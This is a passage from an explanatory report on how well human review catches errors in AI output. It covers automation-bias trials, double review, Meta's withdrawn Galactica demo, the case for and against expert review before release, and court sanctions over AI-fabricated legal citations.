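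In the trial, 66 law students reviewed such cases with or without an AI assistant that recommended whether a case met each legal requirement and highlighted the supporting lines in the court files. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The largest gains came where they would otherwise have had to search long documents, with up to 62% fewer errors. Worledge and colleagues compared the assistant only with no assistant, so they can't separate the effect of the highlighted lines from that of the recommendations. The students were also looking for defects in creditors' paperwork, which is a different task from finding a model's mistakes.

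### Measures that improve detection

A warning beside the answer can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with 72 physicians and a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was based on the average assessment of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

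The gain is worth having, but it could be quite small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the light. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a reviewer more likely to accept it, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. For citations, a product could show the result of a database search next to each reference, because a fixed rule can settle whether the reference exists. It should not mark whether the reference supports the claim unless someone has tested the judge that would decide this.

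Training doesn't seem to help reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined five comparisons from four randomised trials with 616 journal reviewers, and found that workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback did not improve the quality of reviews. The results varied considerably between trials, so a modest benefit remains possible. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with AI training can still be misled, but every physician in their trials had received the training, so the trials can't show whether it made them more careful.

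Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch errors either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing a system's reasons sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify. Making answers easier to verify is therefore more promising than asking the model for explanations. The hospital can plant the same errors in two screens, one with only a reference and one with the relevant passage and its exceptions, and compare how many errors reviewers catch.

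### Two law firms whose reviews failed

Reviewers who are able to find an error can also fail to look for it. At Sullivan & Cromwell, staff did not follow the firm's AI policies for a bankruptcy motion, and the citation review missed the invented material. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the office manual required lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently, and that the firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

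After the opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the problems, the firm re-examined all its filings in the case. It sent the court dozens of corrections to several documents, covering invented authorities, misquotations, wrong page numbers and clerical slips. The firm could therefore find many errors once it looked for them. It could have learned earlier that its citation check was weak by putting a few invented cases into drafts before they were checked.

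At an Illinois firm of about 440 lawyers, several read a brief in a case against the Chicago Housing Authority, but each appears to have relied on someone else to check the citations. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT for part of the brief, knowing that other partners, including the lead counsel, would review her work before filing. The lead counsel told the court that he did not regard checking cases as part of his final review.

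The lead counsel also argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was faulty. The opposing lawyers then found fourteen places where a cited case did not support the statement attached to it, as well as AI errors in two earlier filings. A fabricated citation is easy to prove, and finding one is a good reason to recheck all the document's other references. The court sanctioned both the firm and the partner in December 2025.

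In both cases the opposing lawyers found the errors, and they had a strong reason to look. A hospital has no opponent to check its answers, so it has to assign that task to a named person, and it should tell them whether "review" includes opening each source.

### What a second reviewer adds

Adding another reviewer seems an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether the two people miss the same things. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. That leaves 15. If a second reviewer also catches 70%, and their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the number left is

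50 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 4.5

or about 5. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots, all 15 remain and the organisation has paid twice for the same result.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are visible mistakes, such as a wrong dose, and each reviewer catches 85% of them. The other 10 are omissions, and each reviewer catches 10% of them. A single reviewer still catches 35 of the 50, or 70%.

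| Who reviews the outputs | Visible mistakes left | Omissions left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Two reviewers who work separately | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The second reviewer removes nearly all the remaining visible mistakes but hardly any of the omissions. A hospital that measured only overall recall would expect about 5 errors but get 9.

Older research on dictated medical records shows that a second reviewer can catch a much smaller share of errors than the first. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted the errors in 75 discharge summaries at three points. The speech software's text had 3,892 errors. After a professional transcriptionist corrected it, 195 remained, and after the doctor reviewed and signed it, 163. The transcriptionists removed 95% of the errors, but the doctors removed only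 16% of those left. The doctors reduced medication errors from 14 to 6, while errors in diagnoses stayed at 9 and errors in physical examinations at 14.

The remaining errors may have been harder to spot, or the doctors may have assumed that the transcriptionists had already fixed them. In 83 office notes, the doctors removed 59% of the remaining errors, so recall on one kind of document may not carry over to another. These doctors were also reviewing their own dictation and knew what they had meant to say, an advantage that a pharmacist checking a model's answer doesn't have.

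The hospital can make two reviews more independent by hiding one pharmacist's decision from the other and giving them different tasks. One could compare the model's claims with the sources. The other could read only the doctor's question, list what a safe answer must contain, and then check the model's answer against the list, which should help most with omissions. Reviewing all 10,000 weekly answers twice, at six minutes a review, would take about 54 pharmacists, so the hospital would probably keep double review for questions about high-risk drugs and patients.

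Two separate reviews also help the hospital estimate how many real errors both pharmacists missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors in a batch, the other finds 28, and 21 of these are the same. The second pharmacist found 21 of the first one's 30, which suggests a recall of 70%. If that holds for the whole batch, the 28 errors are 70% of the total, so the batch contains about 40. Together the pharmacists found 37, so about three remain unfound. But if both overlook the same omissions, the calculation leaves those errors out and the estimate will be too low. The hospital could detect this by planting omissions in the batch.

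## Deciding whether wider release should wait for expert review

Even an organisation that knows how many errors a model makes and how many its reviewers catch must still decide whether wider release should wait for review by an expert panel. Meta faced this choice in November 2022 with Galactica, a language model for scientists. It opened a public demo without requiring such a review first, and withdrew the demo on the third day.

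### What Meta knew about Galactica

Meta trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias, databases and computer code. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) expected such models to become the next way people find scientific knowledge. They marked the citations in the training text so that a user could stop at any point in a passage and have the model supply a reference. Galactica did not search for papers, so it generated references from what it had learned in training.

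The researchers tested the largest version on three citation tasks and compared it with search systems.

| Task | Galactica correct | Best search system correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning concept (644 concepts) | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Do the same for concepts from other fields (110 concepts) | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Supply the missing reference in a passage from a paper (1,869 passages) | 36.6% | 8.2% |

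Taylor and colleagues presented these results as a success, and Galactica did beat the search systems easily. But it gave the wrong reference for nearly two-thirds of the passages. The scores measure only whether the model named the right paper, so a wrong answer could be another real paper or an invented one.

The researchers knew that the model made things up. They wrote that a model that stores facts in its weights may blend them, and that products would need some way to verify the output. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the information page for the largest version, describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited topics, despite its high-quality training text, and cautions against using it in products without safeguards.

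### Three days online

The demo opened on 15 November, according to Al-Sibai in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. It carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, but Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promoted it on Twitter as a tool that would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) reproduces his post.

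Scientists soon posted examples of the model's errors. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited nonexistent papers, some under the names of real researchers. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quotes Black as saying that the model's answers were always wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked it for an encyclopedia article about himself and judged 85% of the article incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it about their own fields, and it used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, for example by mixing two related algorithms.

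Meta took the demo down on 17 November but left the models available for researchers to download. LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". He also argued that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps the driver but leaves them in charge.

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, rejected the charge of misuse, arguing that people have to say what they are searching for, and that a tool that finds it whether or not it exists is no help. When Shane asked for a citation for the first proven room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved, the model cited a nonexistent history of the laser. Shane was using a smaller version than the one in the demo, but also got wrong answers to ordinary research questions.

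Meta's researchers later accepted part of the criticism. Willison (2023) quotes Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, who said the overstretched team of eight had released a demo of a base model "without checks", and that relying on disclaimers hadn't worked. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023) that Galactica was a research project and made up less than other models did. But she said Meta had misjudged what people would expect of it, and that today "we would just manage the release".

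### What a panel could have caught

A small panel would almost certainly have found the invented references. Even if only one answer in ten had contained one, a panel that read 50 answers would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9^50). Meta had already put warnings on the demo, so this finding would not have surprised the company. A release gate would have added a limit, set in advance, on how many invented references were acceptable in a tool offered for writing papers.

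Public use revealed other problems, probably faster than a panel would have. Within days, users found that the demo returned nothing for queries such as "AIDS", "racism" and "queer theory", probably because of its automated filters. Specialists checking references in physics or biology might never have typed those words. Taylor said one purpose of the demo was to learn what scientists would ask. A panel also needs to know this to write realistic cases.

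Three days of public criticism did not produce an error rate, because people post the examples they find most striking. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who supported the Galactica team, wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before release, perhaps through trials with limited access. Such trials could have supplied answers to real questions for a panel to grade, while few people relied on those answers.

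It is harder to say whether holding Galactica back would have protected science. Black predicted that false citations would slip into real papers and then spread to others. LeCun replied that the misuse people feared from language models had largely not happened. Zhao and colleagues' estimates for 2025 show that Black was right about false citations getting into papers, but Galactica's demo had been offline for years by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which also made up citations, two weeks after the demo closed, and it reached 100 million weekly users within a year. The Decoder had argued at the time that stopping Galactica would not solve the problem, because researchers might turn to general models that were even less accurate. Holding back one product protects only the people who would have used it, and only if they don't switch to something worse.

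### Arguments for waiting

Black argued for caution because false scientific text is hard to tell from real science. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) make a similar argument about professional work in general. They argue that readers take fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility, and that adding citations doesn't help unless readers can see whether each source supports the claim. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early court cases over invented citations repeatedly said they hadn't known that AI could fabricate, or had thought of it as something like Westlaw.

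Few lawyers could now claim not to know about fabricated citations, so this argument is weaker than it was. Requiring expert review before wider release also doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot. If a panel leads the developer to remove the obvious fabrications, the convincing ones will remain, and users of an approved model will still have to check its output.

Many users don't have time to check a model's output, though. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that a ten-minute AI search can return 10 to 50 references that somebody still has to read. At six minutes each, 50 references would take five hours. In medicine, Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, far more than clinicians can review closely.

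*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives the opposing view that people find time to check when the penalty for not checking is high enough. On this view, lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because a sanction would be worse for them than the work of checking. That is plausible for many lawyers, but Sullivan & Cromwell had strong reasons to check and still filed invented material. Courts have dealt with more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, but this figure doesn't show how well penalties work because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly.

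The people harmed by an error often had no say in the choice of tool. New Jersey's public defender office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, tried generative models and found invented content and missed legal nuance. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls such failure rates unacceptable, because a false citation can affect the outcome of a client's case. An imperfect model might still leave these clients better off than they are with an overworked lawyer alone, which they didn't choose either, but somebody has to compare the model with the existing service to find out.

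Requiring expert review before wider release can also save much repeated work. *From Process to Evidence*, by James Bryan Williams of the New York courts, explains that the state's rules call for lawyers, legal aid groups and judges to assess AI tools themselves. Their tests are small, use different methods and are rarely shared, so each organisation starts from scratch. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 20 hours on a panel for the same product, they would use 20,000 hours of expert time. The developer could instead run one much larger panel and share the results.

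Hospitals have good reasons not to rely entirely on that shared panel. A developer wants its product to pass, and its panel may not know local details, such as the Kenyan abbreviation that AI Consult misread. Each hospital could use the developer's results if it can see the original ratings, and add a short test on its own questions.

### Arguments against waiting

A panel will probably miss rare errors. If a dangerous mistake occurs in one answer in 1,000, a panel that reads 300 answers has a 74% chance of never seeing it. Williams argues that the usual statistics don't apply to generated documents, because each one is unique and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to the next.

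The first objection is correct, and it means expert review before release can't replace checks afterwards. Williams's stronger claim seems to go too far. Every drug question is different too, but a hospital that samples the questions its doctors really ask can still estimate what share of the answers contain a wrong dose. Williams also wants researchers to publish failure rates for each legal task, which would make little sense if nobody could measure them.

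Reviews also go out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that a supplier can update the underlying model without changing the product's name, and the New York City Bar Association keeps its guidance general because the tools change quickly. An update can make fabrication worse, as GPT-5.1 invented more citations than some of the models it replaced. A buyer can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed or to give notice before changing it, and can repeat the panel review when it changes. With monthly updates, a 20-hour review would take 240 hours a year, which is still less time than approving every answer for one week in the hospital example.

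That comparison also weakens the objection that there are too few experts to review a model before wider release. Experts are scarce, but leaving the checks to users only spreads the work among thousands of busy experts. The exception is a small specialty with only a handful of qualified reviewers, where serving on a panel could take them away from patients for weeks.

Delay is a more serious problem. A tenant facing eviction on Friday would not benefit from a better model released next month. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, a language model is the only help available, and suppliers ask whether it is ethical not to use one.

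Tenants without a lawyer are the least able to notice a false citation or an omitted deadline. In New York, people who represent themselves can have the same duty as lawyers to review what they file, and can face the same sanctions. For this group, a short delay for expert review is easier to justify than a long one. A developer could release the safer functions first, such as explaining a court form, while experts test the advice on deadlines.

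### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions a machine makes alone, some require that a person have the final say, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

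Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require. Most of the research suggests that people can't do it reliably. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations solve the problem. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

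Green's second criticism is that oversight gives false assurance and shifts the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who operated it. A hospital would be shifting blame in much the same way if it bought a poor model and then disciplined a pharmacist for approving a bad answer.

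This criticism applies most directly to output approval and the user's own check, because Green is writing about human judgement at the moment of each decision. Green's alternative is much like a release gate. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and show through laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

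Requiring expert review before wider release could itself create false assurance. An "expert-reviewed" label on a product page may lead a doctor to check the model's answers less, even if the panel saw only questions about adults and the patient is a child. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing what the panel tested, how many errors it found and which uses it did not cover. The developer should also test whether doctors check less when they see the label.

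Some of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and facial recognition, where the person overseeing the system often can't look up the right answer, whereas a pharmacist can check the guideline. Green also accepts that better design may help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Whether that is enough for a particular organisation depends on how well its own reviewers catch planted errors.

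### Whether a duty to check is enough

Lawyers, doctors and scientists are already responsible for the accuracy of their work. Courts and bar associations rely heavily on this. They consider expert review before wider release unnecessary because they expect a competent professional to verify every source anyway. LeCun assumes the same in his comparison with a driving assistant.

Williams argues that a duty to verify is not evidence that a tool is reliable or that the checking works. A lawyer deciding how far to rely on a tool needs to know how often it fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams found that the New York rules repeatedly call for this kind of evidence. Because little of it exists, institutions fall back on procedures such as training, checklists and signatures. A signature shows that the lawyer accepts responsibility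 for a filing, but the lawyer could sign in good faith after a check that missed half the errors.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams adds that even a careful lawyer can find an omitted case only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save.

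The duty to check is more useful than this criticism may suggest. A lawyer who opens every cited case will find the fabricated ones without knowing the tool's error rate. For omissions and subtle misreadings, Williams is right that the lawyer needs evidence about the tool, which a developer can collect much more easily. For more than ten years, American courts have accepted software that sorts documents for disclosure, because lawyers can check a sample by hand and measure the software's recall. Performance on that task is easier to measure because the set of documents is fixed, but the precedent shows that courts will accept evidence about a tool.

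### What it costs to avert one error

The arguments so far don't establish how much expert time is worth spending. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 30 of which contain a serious error. Experts spend six minutes on each answer and catch 60% of the errors. The review takes 100 hours and catches 18 errors, or about 5.6 hours per error caught, while the other 12 are missed.

For any model, the cost per error averted is

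hours per error averted = hours per answer ÷ (error rate × recall)

which here is 0.1 ÷ (0.03 × 0.6), or 5.6. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Expert hours per error averted |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Serious errors in 10% of answers | 1.7 |
| Serious errors in 0.3% of answers | 56 |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors | 11 |
| Review takes two minutes, with the same recall | 1.9 |
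| Others would catch half the errors in time anyway | 11 per harmful error |

The estimate for two-minute reviews assumes that reviewers catch as many errors in a third of the time, but they will probably catch fewer. If their recall fell to 20%, each error caught would again take 5.6 hours of review, and 24 errors would get through instead of 12. The example also leaves out the harm from delays and from wrongly rejecting sound answers.

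Spending 5.6 hours on review is far too much to catch a wrong page number but very little to catch a fatal dose. Suppose an average serious error takes 20 hours of staff time to put right. Review then saves time overall only if serious errors occur in more than about 0.8% of answers (0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 20)). If the average harm is ten times greater, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Some harms, such as a death or a wrongful conviction, can't sensibly be measured in hours, and an organisation may decide to review every answer that could cause one.

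An error is less serious if someone can still correct it. A partner may catch a false citation in an internal memo before it reaches a client, but a missed appeal deadline may be impossible to undo, so very few missed deadlines are harmless.

Sending only some answers to experts can save them time. In the earlier study of a small model, the least confident 20% of answers contained 72% of the errors. If that pattern held here, experts would review 200 answers in 20 hours and avert about 13 errors, at 1.5 hours per error. But 17 errors would get through, compared with 12 if experts reviewed every answer, so patients would be worse off unless the hospital used the other 80 hours for something more useful.

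These figures are for output approval, where catching an error averts it directly. If a panel spends the same 100 hours reviewing 1,000 test answers before release, it averts nothing unless someone changes the model, restricts its use or cancels the release. Suppose the developer uses the 18 errors the panel finds to lower the error rate from 3% to 2%. At 10,000 answers a week, that removes 100 errors every week after one 100-hour review. Reviewing all 10,000 answers for approval at the original error rate would take 1,000 hours a week and avert 180 errors.

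The developer also has to correct the panel's count for missed errors. If the panel catches 60% of errors, a model with a true error rate of 3% would seem to have a rate of 1.8% and pass a 2% limit.

The harm from waiting depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose doctors without the model make a serious error on 4% of the same 10,000 weekly questions, compared with 3% when they use it. A two-week delay then causes 200 extra errors. If the review lowers the error rate with the model to 2%, the hospital makes up for the delay after two weeks of use. If the review changes nothing, the delay causes 200 errors and prevents none. But if doctors working alone make errors on only 2% of questions, early release would add 100 errors a week, and the hospital should wait. A hospital that has never measured its doctors' error rate without the model can't tell whether early release would prevent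 errors or add them.

### Choosing among the three forms of review

A release gate is the best choice when many people will use the same version of a model and nobody yet knows how often it fails. It is even more valuable when a release is hard to undo. Meta could switch off the Galactica demo immediately, but when it released its next model, Llama, only to researchers who applied, someone leaked the files within about a week and Meta could not get them back. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the possible harm, the number of patients affected, the amount of clinical oversight and how quickly a team can reverse the change. For a narrow, low-risk change, they would accept a blinded comparison and a monitored introduction. A broad, risky change that is hard to reverse needs a test in the clinic where people will use it.

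Delaying wider release for expert review achieves little if the developer will release the model whatever the panel finds, or if the model changes every week and nobody repeats the review. In those cases the buyer has to run its own test or do without the product.

Output approval suits a small number of high-stakes answers, especially when the recipient can't judge them, as with a patient who gets a treatment plan from a chatbot or a tenant who gets advice on an appeal deadline. The organisation needs enough experts to do the work without rushing, and tests with planted errors should show that they catch serious mistakes. By Green's reasoning, if a model would be too dangerous to use without approval, the case for using it depends entirely on how well the approval works. A model that needs constant correction should go back to the developer.

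Relying on users to check answers is reasonable when they know the subject, can open the sources from the answer and have time to read them, and when a missed error is easy to correct. A scientist looking for background reading meets these conditions. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to verify every reference from a general model but only spot-check tools that extract information from documents they can access. This is sensible for finding fabricated citations, but spot-checking is not enough for a court filing, because legal products with access to real cases still misstated what those cases decided.

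Williams lists the options a lawyer has when an answer can't be checked with reasonable effort. The lawyer can turn down the task, work without the tool, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to verify, or redo the research in full. The lawyer can also check what is practical and accept the remaining risk, which may be fine for an internal memo but is hard to defend when a client could lose the case.

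A hospital will often need more than one of these arrangements. It could require a panel review before the drug model is used beyond one ward, have pharmacists approve answers about high-risk drugs and dialysis patients, and let doctors check routine answers against the guideline. If the panel finds that the model often omits exceptions, the hospital should not rely on doctors to check those answers.

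## Assigning responsibility for errors

When a false citation gets past every check, at least three parties might be responsible: the developer that built the product, the employer that bought it and set the rules for its use, and the professional who signed the document or treated the patient. American courts have mostly held the professional responsible. European law places more duties on the developer and the employer, but many of these don't apply yet.

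### A brief drafted by a legal product

John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case and appealed a sentencing increase for leading others. The trial court had appointed his lawyer at public expense. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the appeal aside to deal with that lawyer's two briefs (*United States v. Farris*, 2026).

The main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspect that Westlaw's AI assistant had written it. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the authorities cited for them, or in any other authority they could find. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing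 so. All the cited authorities were real, so checking only that they existed would not have revealed these errors.

The lawyer said that a staff member had uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he said he was unfamiliar with it. He had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. He admitted he had not properly checked the draft.

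The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the circuit's chief judge and the Kentucky Bar Association for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

The judges also restated that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong before they use it, must carefully check every citation they give the court, and must supervise the work. The Sixth Circuit held that leaving supervision to "staff" was not enough, because the lawyer or another attorney should have supervised the AI's output.

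The court said much less about the product. It warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the 2024 test of legal products by Magesh and colleagues. But it did not find that CoCounsel was defective or consider whether Thomson Reuters bore any responsibility. The company was not a party to the case, and the judges relied on the lawyer's admission that the false quotations came from AI. According to LLRX, the lawyer apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025, so the product was newer than those in the test. *Farris* is therefore some evidence that newer legal products still misquote cases, but one case can't show how often they do.

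### When the lawyer is evasive or the client pays

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) described a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. The lawyer first told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and could not find the quotations. She also named Casetext and vLex, which are AI products, but the court did not establish whether either had produced the errors. The court fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more open.

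In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the client suffered most. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases the defence lawyer cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a further brief he tried to file while the matter was pending.

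| Case | What was wrong | Consequence for the lawyer | Consequence for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | Three false quotations and two misstated decisions | Removed, unpaid and referred for possible discipline | New lawyer and a delayed appeal |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations and five other misrepresentations | $2,500 fine | None apparent |
| *Flycatcher* | 14 invented cases in one brief, then more false citations | $38,877.59 in fees and costs | Lost by default |

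The judge ordered the default judgment in February 2026, without ruling on the client's defence, after finding that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay the fees and costs of the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The client might be able to recover its losses by suing its former lawyer for negligence, but it would have to pay for that lawsuit too.

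Courts tend to be more lenient when a lawyer admits the mistake. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that candour, delay and concealment often affected how severe the consequences were. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer had copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. The Seventh Circuit only admonished him, partly because he was contrite and had cited the cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that the judges also criticised the opposing lawyers for missing the errors, but did not create a formal duty to check an opponent's citations.

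Several people can be responsible for the same document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but penalised only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Judges are also responsible for their staff's work. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed the judge from the case.

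The employer's duties are clearest in Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024 as guidance; state courts and bar authorities set the binding rules. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on how their firm may use generative AI, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. The opinion allows for less checking of a tool designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on it. *Farris* shows the danger of reading this allowance too generously, since the lawyer there had a specialised tool but no experience with it. Sullivan & Cromwell had the kind of policies the opinion requires and still filed invented material.

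### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged.

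The database depends on referrals from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts the details. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to obtain. Above all, it can include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. A brief that misstates a real case may never enter the database if neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer reads that case closely.

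Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them, and 587 involved lawyers. Many entries record a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of punishments.

It is also hard to tell which products caused the errors. Charlotin names a tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, so general chatbots are the tools he names most often. In one entry from April 2026, he lists three fabricated cases and names Lexis+ Protégé, the successor to the Lexis product that Magesh and colleagues tested. These counts can't be used to compare products, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each one.

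Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells legal software and has an interest in reassuring lawyers. The figure is also far too low to use as an error rate, because most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI and nobody checked every citation in the rest.

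### Whether sanctions deter

The total keeps rising because the database only adds cases, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

The true fall is probably smaller, because Charlotin has had less time to add late entries for the third quarter of 2026 than for the first. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current 2,334 for earlier years. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 230 older decisions after 2025 ended, increasing the count for those years by about a third.

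A fall in the number of cases could also mean that the errors have become harder to notice. Elrod wrote that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Better models may only partly explain the change, given GPT-5.1's poor result in the test by Liu and colleagues. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* also notes that newer models cite more cases per document.

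The figures also do not show whether penalties work. In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that received worldwide publicity. American entries involving lawyers still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but lawyers were also using AI much more, and the increase might have been larger without penalties.

Fines alone are probably too small to change much. Of the American entries involving lawyers, 27% record a payment, and the median payment is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to check 20 citations and values the time at $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $600, so a $3,000 fine outweighs the saving only if the lawyer has more than a one-in-five chance of paying it. If courts fined 27% of the lawyers they caught, they would have to catch about three-quarters of those who skipped the check. A suspension, a published opinion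 or a lost client can cost a lawyer far more, so the full penalty is a stronger deterrent than the fine, at least for lawyers who think they might be caught.

Some lawyers keep filing false citations even after a direct warning. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* filed more of them after the judge challenged him. Months before the lawyer in *Fletcher* filed her brief, a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly and warned her that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. We can learn little from these two cases about lawyers who started checking their citations after reading about someone else's punishment, because those lawyers never appear in the database.

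Courts could also require filers to certify that they have checked their filings. The Fifth Circuit considered such a rule in 2024 and rejected it because existing rules already required accurate filings. One state has since changed its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A certificate may remind a careful lawyer to check, but it is weak protection against someone who signs without reading.

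### Rules in medicine and in Europe

In American medicine, federal law makes the clinician's ability to check part of the test for whether a product needs regulating. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so avoid the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives devices. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it must meet four conditions:

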